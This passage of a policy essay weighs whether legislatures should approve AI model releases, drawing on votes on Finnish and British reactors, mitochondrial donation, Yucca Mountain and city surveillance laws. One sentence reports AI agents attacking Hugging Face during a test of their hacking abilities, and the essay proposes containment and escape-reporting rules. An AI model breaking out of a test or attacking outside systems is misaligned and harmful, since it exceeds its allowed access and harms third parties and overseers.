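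If the evaluator misses its deadline, the package should go to members for a vote. The developer then gets an answer by a known date, and an overworked evaluator's silence doesn't count as consent. Congress's fast-track rules can similarly take a measure out of a slow committee, although a chamber determined to delay could set those rules aside. The evaluator's funding should also rise with the number of packages, or members will keep voting on unfinished evaluations.

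Minor updates could follow a quicker route. The Congressional Research Service describes procedures in which a measure takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress disapproves it, or sooner if Congress approves it. Model M's developer might use such a procedure to add a translation tool. A new hacking tool would still need approval.

### How many votes a year

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models stay at the top of its index of AI capabilities for a median of about seven weeks. If only models that took first place needed a vote, a legislature would consider seven or eight a year.

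Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted four packages a year, the legislature would receive 20. The real number would probably be higher, since a model can be dangerous without being the best. Even with 20, if each review took 60 days, three or four would be in progress at any time. Three days of hearings per package would take up 60 days of the committee's year. The full chamber could manage more easily, because two hours of debate on each package would take only 40 hours.

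Expiry dates add to this workload. If all 20 models stayed on the market and their approvals lasted 12 months, the legislature would also have 20 renewals a year. It could put them in one annual bill, but unless members could vote on each model separately, those who wanted to drop one might have to reject them all.

A 60-day review is longer than the seven weeks that a leading developer typically stays ahead. If all domestic developers have to wait equally long, none loses its place to another, but a foreign company that doesn't have to wait could benefit.

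Approving a class of models would need far fewer votes. A legislature could permit any model that scores below a set level on tests for biological and cyber dangers and has safeguards that meet a published standard. A regulator would then decide whether each model qualified. Developers would all face the same rules, so a company with friends in the legislature would have less chance to win special terms. However, members would be approving models that don't exist yet, as they would by accepting Model M's broad right to update. The tests might also miss dangers nobody had foreseen when members voted.

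Combining individual votes with class approvals seems more workable. Members would vote individually on the first model to reach a new level of danger, such as the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology. Later models at that level could use a class approval if the regulator confirmed that their developers had answered the same questions in their safety cases. That might mean one or two major votes in most years, which would give members time to study each package. The first developer would have unusual influence, however, because its terms could become the standard for everyone else. Members should therefore write the class approval themselves, under an open rule, after hearing from that developer's rivals and critics.

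### Voting before training, internal use or release

Even a careful vote on release can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. A legislature that voted only on public releases would not yet have had a package to consider.

Members could vote earlier, but they would have less evidence.

| Vote before | Evidence available | What the vote could not prevent |
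|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecasts, results from older models and plans for security | Dangers that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | Tests of the new model in a contained setting | Accidents during training or those tests |
| Public release | Tests of the final system and records of how staff used it | Accidents during training, testing or internal use |

O'Keefe exempts testing and development because agencies can't submit a detailed proposal until they know how a system behaves. Model M's developer likewise can't show how often its filters fail until it has a model to test them on. If members voted before training, they would also have to rely on the developer's predictions, which are the hardest part of a safety case to check.

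A complete exemption for testing would leave out the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened. A developer could also exploit the exemption by calling a service with a million users a test. O'Keefe recognises this risk and wants Congress to define testing carefully. For commercial models, the definition could exclude paying customers and cap the number of outside users.

The legislature could then pass general rules for training and testing in an ordinary bill that members can amend, and vote on individual models later. The rules might require developers to keep test systems away from the open internet, let outside monitors watch the most dangerous tests, and report any escape from containment within hours. A regulator would license and inspect the company's facilities. It could check new containment methods between votes, so the legislature would not have to approve each training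 run.

Legislatures should usually vote on an individual model before its public release, when the evidence is strongest. They should vote earlier if the developer wants to give the model wide powers inside the company, such as running AI research with little human supervision. In that earlier vote, public terms would matter less than security and access to the company's own computers, so members could consider a shorter package on internal use and return to the rest before release. In either case, the regulator needs the power to stop a dangerous test at once, because a legislature could not meet in time.

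## How legislatures have voted on technical approvals

No legislature appears to have voted on a package like Model M's, but several have voted on other dangerous or disputed technologies after experts reviewed them. The table covers five sets of such votes in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Decision | Who drafted it | Expert review before the vote | What members could do | Time in the legislature |
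|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish reactors, 1993–2014 | The cabinet, after a company applied | A preliminary assessment by the nuclear safety authority | Reverse the cabinet's decision or keep it unchanged | About two to seven months |
| British reactor designs, 2010–2026 | A minister, after the industry applied | Advice from nuclear and environmental regulators | Approve or reject the regulations | 40 days in 2026 |
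| Mitochondrial donation in Britain, 2015 | Health ministers | Three scientific reviews and an ethics inquiry | Approve or reject the regulations | About ten weeks |
| Yucca Mountain waste site, 2002 | The US Energy Department and the president | About two decades of study, with outside reviewers | Override Nevada's objection or let it stand | Three months |
| Police surveillance in US cities, since 2016 | The police department | A privacy board, in some cities | Approve, amend or refuse | Usually weeks or months |

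In all five, a public body wrote the text that members voted on. Companies applied for the reactors, but ministers could refuse an application before it reached the legislature. Model M's developer would send its own text directly to the legislature, so members could not assume that anyone had screened it first.

### Finland's reactors

Under Finland's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), a company that wants to build a large reactor first asks the cabinet for a decision in principle, a finding that the project is "in line with the overall good of society". The safety authority makes a preliminary assessment, the company publishes a report on the project, and the ministry holds a public meeting near the site. The host municipality can stop the project by withholding its support. The cabinet's approval includes the conditions that safety requires. Parliament can then reverse the decision or leave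 it in force "as such".

Penttinen (2025) confirms in *Nuclear Energy in Finland* that Parliament can't amend the decision or add conditions, and that nobody can appeal against it. By her count, members have rejected one decision to build a reactor and approved four.

| Year | Project | Votes for and against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A fifth reactor for Finland | 90–107 | The industry did not apply again until 2000. |
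| 2002 | Olkiluoto 3 | 107–92 | The owner expected to finish it in 2009. It came online in 2022. |
| 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 | 120–72 | The owner never applied for a construction licence. |
| 2010 | Hanhikivi 1 | 121–71 | The company switched to a Russian reactor and needed a new decision. |
| 2014 | Hanhikivi 1, with the Russian reactor | 115–74 | The company ended the contract after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. |

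Finland's parliament approved three new reactors, but only one was built. Olkiluoto 4 failed partly because its approval had a deadline. Its owner was still struggling with Olkiluoto 3 and asked for five more years, but the government refused.

In 1993, members could tolerate the result of rejecting a new reactor (the fallback, in the agenda-setter model) because Finland's four existing reactors would keep running. By 2002, two elections had changed the membership, and supporters could argue that a new reactor would help Finland meet its greenhouse gas commitments. Seventeen more members voted for a new reactor that year than in 1993.

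The table leaves out the energy company Fortum's application for another reactor at Loviisa, which never reached Parliament because the cabinet turned it down in 2010. The votes in Parliament are therefore an incomplete record of Finnish scrutiny.

Finnish law also stops a company from making the vote a formality. Until Parliament decides, the applicant may not sign binding contracts for the reactor, manufacture its main parts or excavate large underground spaces. Otherwise it could tell members that a rejection would waste billions. A law on AI packages could similarly forbid developers to sign up customers for a new model before the vote. Model M's developer would still have paid for training by then, but fewer hospitals would have a reason to lobby members.

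Parliament votes so early that the company may not have chosen a reactor type. The safety authority assesses the available types from general information, and detailed engineering comes later, when the company applies to the cabinet for separate licences to build and operate the reactor. Members therefore decide whether the country should have another reactor and leave most of the safety case to others. A vote on Model M's release would come after the product was finished, and there might be no further licence to obtain.

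The Finnish procedure also relies on reactors changing slowly. The 1987 Act requires a full safety assessment of a reactor only once every ten years. It has no rules for altering a decision in principle, so, as Penttinen explains, officials judge case by case whether a change needs a new one. They could manage that when Hanhikivi 1 changed reactors once in four years, but Model M's developer might retrain its model several times during one summer recess.

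### Finland gives up the vote

Finland's Parliament has voted to give up this power. World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* reports that the government submitted a new Nuclear Energy Act on 12 March 2026. The Act leaves decisions in principle to the cabinet or, for plants with a thermal output of up to 50 megawatts, to a ministry. The cabinet will send Parliament a report on its decision. Helsinki Times wrote of an earlier draft that Parliament would no longer vote on these decisions. Members can debate a report, but Finland's constitution doesn't allow a confidence vote on one.

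Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, passed the new Act by 126 votes to 61, with 12 members absent. The Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 69/2026 rd* (2026) dates the session to 17 June. The government intended the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The government wanted to speed up nuclear projects and make Finland more attractive to investors. STT Info's *Vastalause*, a dissenting opinion on the bill, objects that the bill's drafters had energy companies' interests in mind. The 61 votes against the bill do not show how many members wanted to keep their say over reactors. Juha Viitala, a Social Democrat, told the Eduskunta that his party objected to bringing nuclear weapons into Finland and that the bill would otherwise be acceptable.

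A reasonable argument for dropping the vote on small reactors is that if a company builds the same design ten times, ten votes add delay and little new information. That argument is weaker for large plants, which Finland has built rarely and at great expense, but the new Act ends the vote on those too. Switzerland, by contrast, has let citizens demand a referendum on nuclear licences. A legislature with 20 AI packages a year would face the same pressure to drop votes much sooner than Finland did, and could hand every decision to ministers when it only needed to hand over the routine ones.

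### Britain's reactor designs

Before anyone can use a new type of reactor in Britain, a minister has to decide that its benefits outweigh the harm its radiation could do to health, a decision known as justification. The industry supplies much of the evidence. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026) explains that the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, often makes the application because the decision covers a type of reactor and any company can rely on it. A legislature could approve AI models by class in the same way.

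Parliament has approved every reactor design that has come before it this way. Both houses accepted regulations for the French EPR and the American AP1000 in 2010, and for the ABWR, which the Japanese company Hitachi wanted to build in Wales, in 2015. Only the EPR is under construction in Britain. Toshiba, which had backed the AP1000, and Hitachi withdrew from their British projects.

The latest approval was for a small Rolls-Royce reactor, for which the trade body applied in July 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification* reports that the minister had to weigh benefits such as jobs and lower carbon emissions against the radiation risk to workers and the public. The nuclear and environmental regulators gave advice, and a public consultation drew 50 responses. The minister's decision, *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor*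 (2026), came out on 13 March, 20 months after the application.

Parliament needed much less time. The government laid the regulations on 3 June. UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that two scrutiny committees had considered them by 17 June, both houses debated them on 7 July, and the procedure ended on 13 July. Members could approve or reject the regulations but not amend them, and the procedure had no formal comment stage, unlike the super-affirmative procedure.

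Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) reproduces the Lords debate. Three people spoke: a Liberal Democrat, a Conservative, and a minister, who opened and closed the debate. Their speeches total about 2,600 words, or roughly 17 minutes at 150 words a minute.

Both opposition speakers supported the regulations. One asked whether spending on small reactors would slow renewable energy. The other asked about the price of the electricity, delivery dates and the role of a state-owned energy company. Neither asked how the government had estimated the radiation risk, although the decision depended on weighing that risk. The minister replied that the regulations did not settle cost-effectiveness, which the government would consider separately.

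The Commons debated the instrument in a small committee that afternoon, according to UK Parliament. Such committees can debate an instrument for up to 90 minutes but cannot reject it. The whole House then decides without further debate.

The first small reactor to reach Parliament got no special attention. Other nuclear instruments that summer attracted about as many speakers. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) also records three people making four speeches, on amendments to existing rules. In a Commons committee, three people made five speeches on subsidies for existing nuclear plants.

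A short debate was easier to defend here than it would be for Model M. All three speakers in the Lords stressed that Rolls-Royce still needed environmental permits, a site licence and planning consent, so regulators would examine the reactor again before anyone built it. The reactor is also a pressurised water reactor, a type that engineers have operated since the 1950s, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a new frontier model. The Rolls-Royce application took two years. At the rate Epoch AI found, about 15 models would have led its index in that time.

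### Mitochondrial donation

Some women have faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, and risk passing severe diseases to their children. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child carries a small amount of DNA from a third person, which a daughter can pass on to her own children. British law did not allow the treatment, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit it through regulations.

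The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, then asked a panel of scientists for reports in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the methods were unsafe but wanted further experiments before doctors used them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe and effective enough.

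Public consultation gave conflicting results. The HFEA found broad support in 2012, using a representative survey and workshops as well as an open questionnaire. When the government invited comments on draft regulations in 2014, most respondents were opposed. A consultation on Model M would probably have the same problem, because people who feel strongly or have money at stake are the most likely to respond.

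On 3 February 2015 the Commons debated the regulations for 90 minutes and approved them by 382 votes to 128. Parties let their members vote as they chose. In the Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Deben proposed waiting for a joint committee to examine the treatment's safety and legality. Peers rejected his proposal by 280 to 48 and then approved the regulations.

Opponents had a point about the timing, since scientists had not finished all the experiments that the panel wanted. But even after the vote, a clinic needed both a licence and the HFEA's approval for each patient, and the regulations permitted the treatment only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA commissioned a fourth scientific review and did not let clinics apply until December 2016. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies with undetectable or low levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA.

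Of the five cases, this is probably the most useful for AI. Members answered an ethical question that experts could not answer for them, and a regulator decided when the evidence was good enough to go ahead. Members also knew what they were approving, because the regulations described the permitted methods and ministers could not extend them without returning to Parliament. The right to update Model M would let its developer change what had been approved without returning to the legislature.

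However, the regulator's task was much easier than it would be for AI. It could approve patients one at a time, and doctors could follow each child's health and measure the share of faulty mitochondria in the child's cells. A public release of Model M could reach millions of people in its first week, and testers have no equivalent way to measure whether it is dangerous.

### Yucca Mountain

In 2002 Congress approved Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site of a repository for the country's most radioactive waste, but the site still has no repository. Under a 1982 law, the president could recommend a site, but the host state could object. The objection stood unless both chambers overrode it with a joint resolution, which members could not amend.

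The Energy Department had studied the mountain for about two decades, and since 1987 Congress had barred it from studying any other site. In December 2001 Congress's auditors reported that the department still had nearly 300 pieces of technical work to complete for the nuclear regulator. The next month the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body, called the technical basis for the department's predictions "weak to moderate".

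President Bush recommended the site in February, and Nevada's governor objected in April. In May the House voted 306 to 117 to override him. In July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution, then passed it by voice vote. Part of the reason for these majorities is that if Nevada's objection had stood, the waste would have remained at reactors in dozens of other states, whose members greatly outnumbered Nevada's.

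Approval only let the Energy Department apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence, which it did not do until 2008. Several things had gone wrong by then or went wrong soon after:

- In 2004 a federal court threw out the safety standard because it covered only 10,000 years. The government later extended it to a million years, so members had approved the site before anyone knew what standard it would have to meet.
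- Nevada kept fighting the project in court and refused it permits for water.
- Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, became Senate majority leader in 2007 and worked to cut the project's budget.
- The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding the project.

The commission's staff finished their safety review in 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, but that the department did not control the land and water it needed. Yucca Mountain therefore stalled mainly because its opponents could still block it elsewhere after they lost the vote.

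In Finland, the municipality of Eurajoki could have vetoed a nuclear waste repository, but its council accepted one in 2000. Parliament then approved the government's decision in principle by 159 votes to 3 in May 2001. According to Finland's economy ministry (TEM, 2026), the operator applied for an operating licence in December 2021, and the safety authority found in August 2026 that the repository met the legal requirements. The authority also proposed conditions, including an update to the long-term safety case. European Pravda reported in October that the government had granted the licence, the first of its kind in the world. The safety authority still has to inspect the site before the operator can bury any waste.

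Local consent doesn't fully explain the difference, since the two countries also have different geology and politics. But Eurajoki had agreed to the project before Parliament voted, whereas Congress voted to overrule Nevada. Model M has no single host community to ask, because the people who might suffer from an attack could live anywhere, and most would never have used the model.

In how it can be tested, Yucca Mountain resembles AI more closely than the reactors do. Nobody can test a repository for 10,000 years, so the department relied on predictions about water, rock and corroding metal. Congress could vote on incomplete evidence because years of licensing had to follow before any waste arrived. Model M, by contrast, could be in use the day after the vote, and its opponents might have no later chance to stop it.

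### Police surveillance in American cities

Since 2016, more than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws that require elected members to approve police surveillance technology, such as cameras that read number plates. Typically, the police department writes a report on a technology's effects and a policy for using it. The city holds a public hearing, and the council votes. Departments then report each year on how they used the equipment. Unlike the national legislatures in the other four cases, councils can usually amend the policy.

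Councils seem to rarely reject proposals outright, and have more often changed them. In September 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch live footage from private security cameras, but only as a 15-month trial.

Supervisors can also misjudge public opinion. In November 2022 they voted 8 to 3, under a related state law on police military equipment, to let police use robots to kill people in extreme circumstances. They withdrew the permission a week later, after protests. They could do this easily because the police had not yet used a robot this way. Reversing the release of Model M after a week could be harder, because thousands of customers might have already built it into their own products.

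Expert advice doesn't bind councils. In 2023, San Diego's council approved a network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers against its privacy board's advice. The city also found that its law covered hundreds of technologies already in use, so it had to give departments more time and later narrowed the law. An AI law could create the same backlog if it required a vote on every model already on the market.

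Members can't vote on a technology that officials fail to identify. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied Seattle's surveillance law and compared it with those of five other cities. They found notable cases in which city employees had not recognised that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. Model M's developer would know what it had built, but a hospital that bought a scheduling tool might not know that the tool ran on Model M, and so might not report a failure as an AI incident.

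In March 2024 San Francisco's voters weakened the city's procedure for approving surveillance technology. Police can now use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and can continue after that unless the supervisors vote to disapprove. The supervisors can therefore no longer block a technology by withholding approval, and must vote to stop it after officers have had up to a year to get used to it.

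Surveillance technology comes closest of the five to AI's pace of change, because suppliers can add features to installed cameras through software updates. A council that approved cameras for counting traffic may later find that they can recognise faces. Testing is also less mature than it is for reactors, and councils often depend on what the supplier tells the police. But a bad camera policy mostly affects one city, while a serious failure of Model M's biological safeguards could affect people in every country.

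### What a low rejection rate can mean

These legislatures have approved far more than they have rejected, and British statutory instruments are an extreme example. The Hansard Society counted fewer than 20 rejections among about 170,000 instruments between 1950 and 2014, or roughly one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected one in 1979.

That figure can mislead because most of these instruments stand unless either house votes to annul them, and MPs rarely debate them. It also leaves out instruments that ministers withdrew, including those with the errors that the Hansard Society found to be so common. The rate for instruments that need a vote is more relevant to Model M, but even that doesn't account for what ministers changed beforehand. The small number of US rules that Congress has overturned is hard to interpret for the same reason.

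Two legislatures with the same rejection rate can provide very different protection. Suppose developers prepare 100 packages for each legislature, and 30 in each set have a serious flaw. In the strict legislature, developers expect members to find flaws, so they fix 28 before submitting, and members reject the other two. In the lax one, developers fix nothing, and members happen to catch two of the 30. Both reject 2% of packages, but the strict legislature approves no flawed packages and the lax one approves 28.

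Observers could tell them apart by looking beyond the votes.

| Evidence | If drafters adjust beforehand | If members scrutinise weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier drafts | Terms become stricter after members or their advisers object. | Drafts barely change, or change for other reasons. |
| Withdrawn packages | Developers withdraw packages that run into trouble. | Developers rarely withdraw anything. |
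| Questions | Members press the developer on its weakest claims. | Members mostly discuss other subjects. |
| Later audits | Approved packages have few serious flaws. | Approved packages have many. |
| A change in procedure | Packages become looser if members lose their vote. | Packages stay much the same. |

The Finnish votes look like real scrutiny, since Finland's parliament rejected one decision in five, the 2002 vote was close, and the cabinet refused a project of its own accord. The Lords debate on the Rolls-Royce reactor looks weak on its own because nobody questioned the radiation assessment. But regulators had already spent months on the application, and a minister who expected them to object would have had little reason to lay the regulations before the UK Parliament. Most of the adjustment to the proposal may have happened before Parliament saw it, in response to regulators rather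 than members.

A package that an AI developer submitted directly to the legislature would not go through such a filter. The same rejection rate should therefore worry members more for AI packages than for British regulations, unless a regulator with the power to refuse the packages has already reviewed them.

Finland's new Act offers a chance to see what happens when a legislature loses its vote. If the cabinet starts to approve projects on looser terms than before, that would suggest Parliament's vote had restrained it. Other factors will complicate the comparison. Penttinen notes that a 2023 study found record public support for nuclear power, so Parliament might have approved more projects anyway, and small reactors raise different questions from large ones.

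Audits could give a faster answer for AI. In the example, 28 of the lax legislature's 98 approved packages are flawed. If independent reviewers thoroughly re-examined ten of the 98, chosen at random, they would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one flawed package. In the strict legislature they would find none. A real audit would be less certain, because reviewers also miss flaws. The reviewers would also have to finish before newer models replaced the ones under review.

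A legislature could also test its committee before a real package arrives. It could hire safety engineers to write a realistic package for an invented model and hide ten serious flaws in it, such as a trial that used an older version of the filters or a claim that rests entirely on a redacted page. If the committee found only two of the ten, its members would know they needed better advisers before they voted on Model M.

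## Whether the vote gives democratic control

If the committee finds all ten hidden flaws, members can trust it to judge Model M's package, but they might still have little control over what happens to the model. They can vote only on terms the developer chose, and a rejection may hurt their own constituents. Three of the standards political theorists have proposed for democratic control are useful tests of such a vote. Two practical tests are also useful, namely whether members have a real alternative to approval and whether they can reverse it later.

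### Control of the agenda

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) argues that an association whose members regard each other as political equals would need to give them equal votes, a chance to be heard and an opportunity to learn about the alternatives. He then describes a scheme that provides all three but is still undemocratic. Everyone may debate and vote, but only on matters put on the agenda by an executive committee that is open only to the largest property owners. The association would never act against the owners' interests, because no proposal to do so would reach a vote.

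Dahl therefore adds that members must control the agenda and that their policies must be "always open to change". A yes-or-no vote on Model M resembles the property owners' scheme, since only the developer can propose terms. But the legislature could pass an ordinary law abolishing the yes-or-no procedure or banning hacking tools, so it would keep final control over AI policy even though the developer controlled the agenda for one release. In the United States, that final control may be hard to use because a president who sided with the developer could veto the law.

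Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued more broadly in 1962 that people also exercise power when they limit public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to them (quoted in Carpenter 2023, *Agenda Democracy*). Letting members amend Model M's package would not solve this problem, because they could rewrite every line about pathogens and hacking without discussing whether the model will put hospital staff out of work.

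Khan finds a similar limit in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint defines safety as protection from catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan considers this definition defensible but convenient for developers, because it omits the harms that cost a company most to deal with under ordinary regulation.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control of an agenda from a more general bias in the political system. A legislature would need to respond to each differently. If Model M's developer deliberately left jobs out of its package, members could require a list of the issues it considered and excluded. If nobody at the company thought about jobs, the list wouldn't mention them, and people outside it would need a way to raise the subject.

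Carpenter emphasises petitions for this reason. Opponents of slavery in Britain and the United States used petitions to make legislatures take up the issue, although many people in earlier debates had assumed that legislatures could not or should not do so. The agenda test for Model M therefore covers both whether members can put their own terms to a vote and whether the public can get a new question considered.

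### The power to contest a decision

The philosopher Philip Pettit cares less about who writes the text. In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), he points out that only a magistrate could propose a law in the Roman Republic, but he had to persuade an assembly of citizens to vote for it. Citizens could also appeal to officials called tribunes if a magistrate treated them badly. Pettit argues that people today can likewise control a government by means other than elections, such as challenging it in court, criticising it in the media, protesting, complaining to an ombudsman, and demanding reasons for what it does.

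These powers can work even when nobody uses them, because officials who know that people could challenge a decision may avoid making a bad one. Pettit calls this virtual control. The prospect of a vote can similarly lead a developer to make concessions beforehand. But Pettit is writing about governments, which often have a legal duty to explain themselves. A private developer may have none, so a law on deployment packages would have to create one. For example, a security researcher who found a jailbreak in Model M should be able to file an objection that the developer must answer before the vote.

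Legislatures may find it harder than agencies to give reasons for their decisions, because a majority can reject a package without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Suppose three members agree that Model M needs both working filters and sound vetting. The first thinks it has both, the second trusts only the filters and the third trusts only the vetting. The package fails by two votes to one, even though two of the three accept the filters and two accept the vetting.

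Pettit notes that any group voting by majority on connected questions can end up with inconsistent views like these. A legislature that wants to explain a rejection should therefore also vote on its reasons and resolve any conflict before it sends the package back. Otherwise the developer won't know what to fix, and people who wanted the release will have no stated reason to dispute.

### Consent without blind deference

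Cristina Lafont, another philosopher, sets a stricter standard. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that people don't govern themselves if they have to defer blindly to others' decisions. *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), her reply to one critic, treats the absence of blind deference as a minimal condition of self-government. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she goes further and denies that theories expecting such deference are theories of democracy at all.

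An equal vote alone doesn't meet this condition. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a commentary on Lafont, explains that citizens must also be able to shape the content of laws to fit their own judgments about justice. By that standard, a yes-or-no vote on Model M is not enough, even if every member understands the package.

Lafont's critics think she asks too much when a decision depends on technical knowledge. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* uses the example of climate engineering to argue that deference to experts isn't blind, because citizens can give the experts' greater knowledge as their reason for deferring. Goodin, in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, thinks complete agreement on every law is unattainable. He sees a large middle ground in which people use their own judgment to decide when, how far and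 to whom to defer.

Goodin's version gives a legislature a standard it could meet. A member doesn't have to test Model M's filters herself, but she needs grounds for trusting the people who did, such as what access they had, who paid them and whether they have criticised other developers. If she votes yes because independent testers failed to break the filters, she has a reason of her own, but she is deferring blindly if she relies on the developer's assurance that the redacted pages are convincing. She has no reason to defer to engineers on whether help for hospitals justifies a small risk to everyone else.

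Another of Dahl's criteria is that members can learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences "within reasonable limits as to time". A safety case describes only the terms the developer wants. So that members know what they would give up by approving the package, the legislature could also require results for at least one stricter version, such as Model M with tighter filters, and an estimate of how many legitimate requests those filters would block.

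### A real alternative and a way back

Members have a real alternative to approval only if they can tolerate what would happen after a no vote. The committee should therefore find out what that would be, and should not rely on the developer for the answer.

An approval passes the reversal test if the legislature could end or tighten it six months later without the developer's consent. A legal power to revoke is of little use once customers depend on the model, and of no use once the developer has published the weights. The result also affects how much the other tests matter, because members can accept weaker evidence for a trial they can stop than for a permanent release.

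### The ratification objection

A bare yes-or-no vote fails the agenda test, which its critics consider a fatal defect. The approved terms carry the authority of an elected legislature, even though its members had no part in writing them. Carpenter quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

In June 2026 Khan warned policymakers that merely "ratifying private companies' proposals" would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. Khan was discussing OpenAI's draft framework for federal law, not the release of a model, and wanted policymakers to develop their own capacity to make policy. The warning applies even more strongly to a yes-or-no vote on a deployment package, because Congress can at least amend a company's draft law. However, a bad package would have a narrower effect than a bad federal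 law, since it covers one model rather than every developer.

Khan also argues that a government evaluator using standards set by industry could be worse than a more modest body, because it would lend official credibility to companies' preferences. A yes-or-no vote could do the same. Today it is clear that developers choose their own terms of release, but if a legislature approved Model M's package after a short debate, the developer could describe the same terms as the will of the people.

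### The case for a yes-or-no vote

Defenders can reply that legislatures routinely approve texts that others have written, including treaties, regulations and most government bills. Carpenter notes that the democratic thinkers James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both designed ideal republics in which the people who voted on proposals had no power to make them.

These precedents support a vote on a minister's text more strongly than a vote on a company's. Roman magistrates had to win elections, and voters or legislators can remove a minister, but Model M's developer answers mainly to its investors. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a minister to negotiate changes and submit the package as a government proposal, so that someone accountable has chosen the terms.

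A second defence is that a veto shapes what the developer writes. The bargaining results show that it does, but only to the extent that members can accept the consequences of using it. Pettit's virtual control has the same limit, because it depends on people being clearly able to use their power.

Defenders of the vote can also point out that voters can punish legislators for how they vote. Voters cannot remove an AI developer, and a legislator can now say that she had no part in any release, which she could not say after a recorded vote. Voters might well act on that record, since AI mattered to most respondents in the November 2026 exit poll.

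But a voter who dislikes how her representative voted on Model M may still support him because of taxes or health care. By the next election, several newer models may have replaced the one he approved. He can also appeal to both sides by saying he disliked the hacking version but had to accept it to get the rest. Recorded votes on amendments would make that harder, because voters could check whether he supported stricter vetting when he had the chance. Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for an open rule than for a closed one.

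*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for judging decisions about AI. It separates five tasks that a democratic process can take over from a company or government: informing a decision, specifying it, making it binding, starting the process automatically, and deciding how such processes work. Under a law requiring a yes-or-no vote on every package, the legislature would perform the last three, but the developer would still specify the decision. A yes-or-no vote on Model M reverses the roles at the framework's second level, where a democratic process writes a decision that the company may veto.

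The vote would improve on current law, which gives legislators no say over individual releases, but it would not let them control the terms.

### Objections to legislative review

Some critics object to any legislative vote on a model, even one with amendments, because they expect gridlock. O'Keefe raises this concern about his own proposal for Congress. Pettit considers the more general argument that a government with many veto points will struggle to act. He concedes that this describes the United States, where the two chambers and the president can block each other, but he denies that it describes Australia. An Australian government needs the support of the lower house to stay in office, so its members vote together, and it usually reaches a compromise with the Senate.

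In the Australian system, the lower house's vote on Model M may be a formality if the government has a disciplined majority and supports the model's release. Congress is a more independent check but is more likely to stall. A guaranteed vote by a fixed date would prevent Congress from ignoring a package, though the chambers could still disagree. Under an approval procedure, that disagreement would keep the model off the market, which a legislature should accept only for models dangerous enough to justify it.

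Pettit suggests that lobbying is also easier in Washington. A lobbyist there may need to persuade only a few legislators, sometimes just one, to block a policy. In Australia a lobbyist has to win over a minister or a whole party. Lobbying on that scale is more likely to become public, so lobbyists have to argue that what they want serves the common good. Pettit offers this as a tentative explanation that needs testing. If he is right, an approval procedure in Congress would help rivals who want to stop Model M, while a disapproval procedure would help its developer.

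Handing the decision to an agency would not remove the pressure. Khan writes that a body that can update its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party. Such a body also needs staff who have worked at AI companies, and those staff may want to return to them. Khan proposes conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before people change jobs. A legislature could apply similar rules to committee staff and disclose every meeting members hold with the developer or its rivals while a package is under review.

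The argument about partisanship is strongest for decisions that affect particular places. In an earlier article, *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit observes that governments tend to favour marginal seats when they have discretion, and that independent electoral commissions avoid this problem when they draw constituency boundaries. If legislators chose which hospitals got Model M's hacking version, they might favour those in closely contested districts. Legislators should therefore set the criteria and let an agency apply them, but this does not justify letting the agency decide whether private companies may sell hacking tools at all.

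Delay also does harm, which sometimes outweighs the benefit of a review. In the earlier example, Model M saves two lives a year and causes 0.1 deaths a year on average, so delaying it 90 days for a review would lose about half a life. Even if the review removed the whole risk, it would take nearly five years to make up for the delay, and by then the model would be obsolete. But if the developer has underestimated the danger and the true average is one death a year, a review that halved the risk would make up for the delay in about six months. Legislative review is therefore easiest to justify when members have good reason to doubt the developer's estimate, or when the possible harm is too large to judge by an average.

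Approval could also shield the developer from blame, because after an accident the developer could tell a court that it followed terms the legislature had approved. Khan raises the same issue about OpenAI's blueprint, which rejects blanket protection from liability but doesn't say whether compliance would be a defence or only evidence of reasonable care. The law should settle what legal weight approval carries before the first vote. It could treat approval as evidence of care at most, and disregard it if the developer withheld something important.

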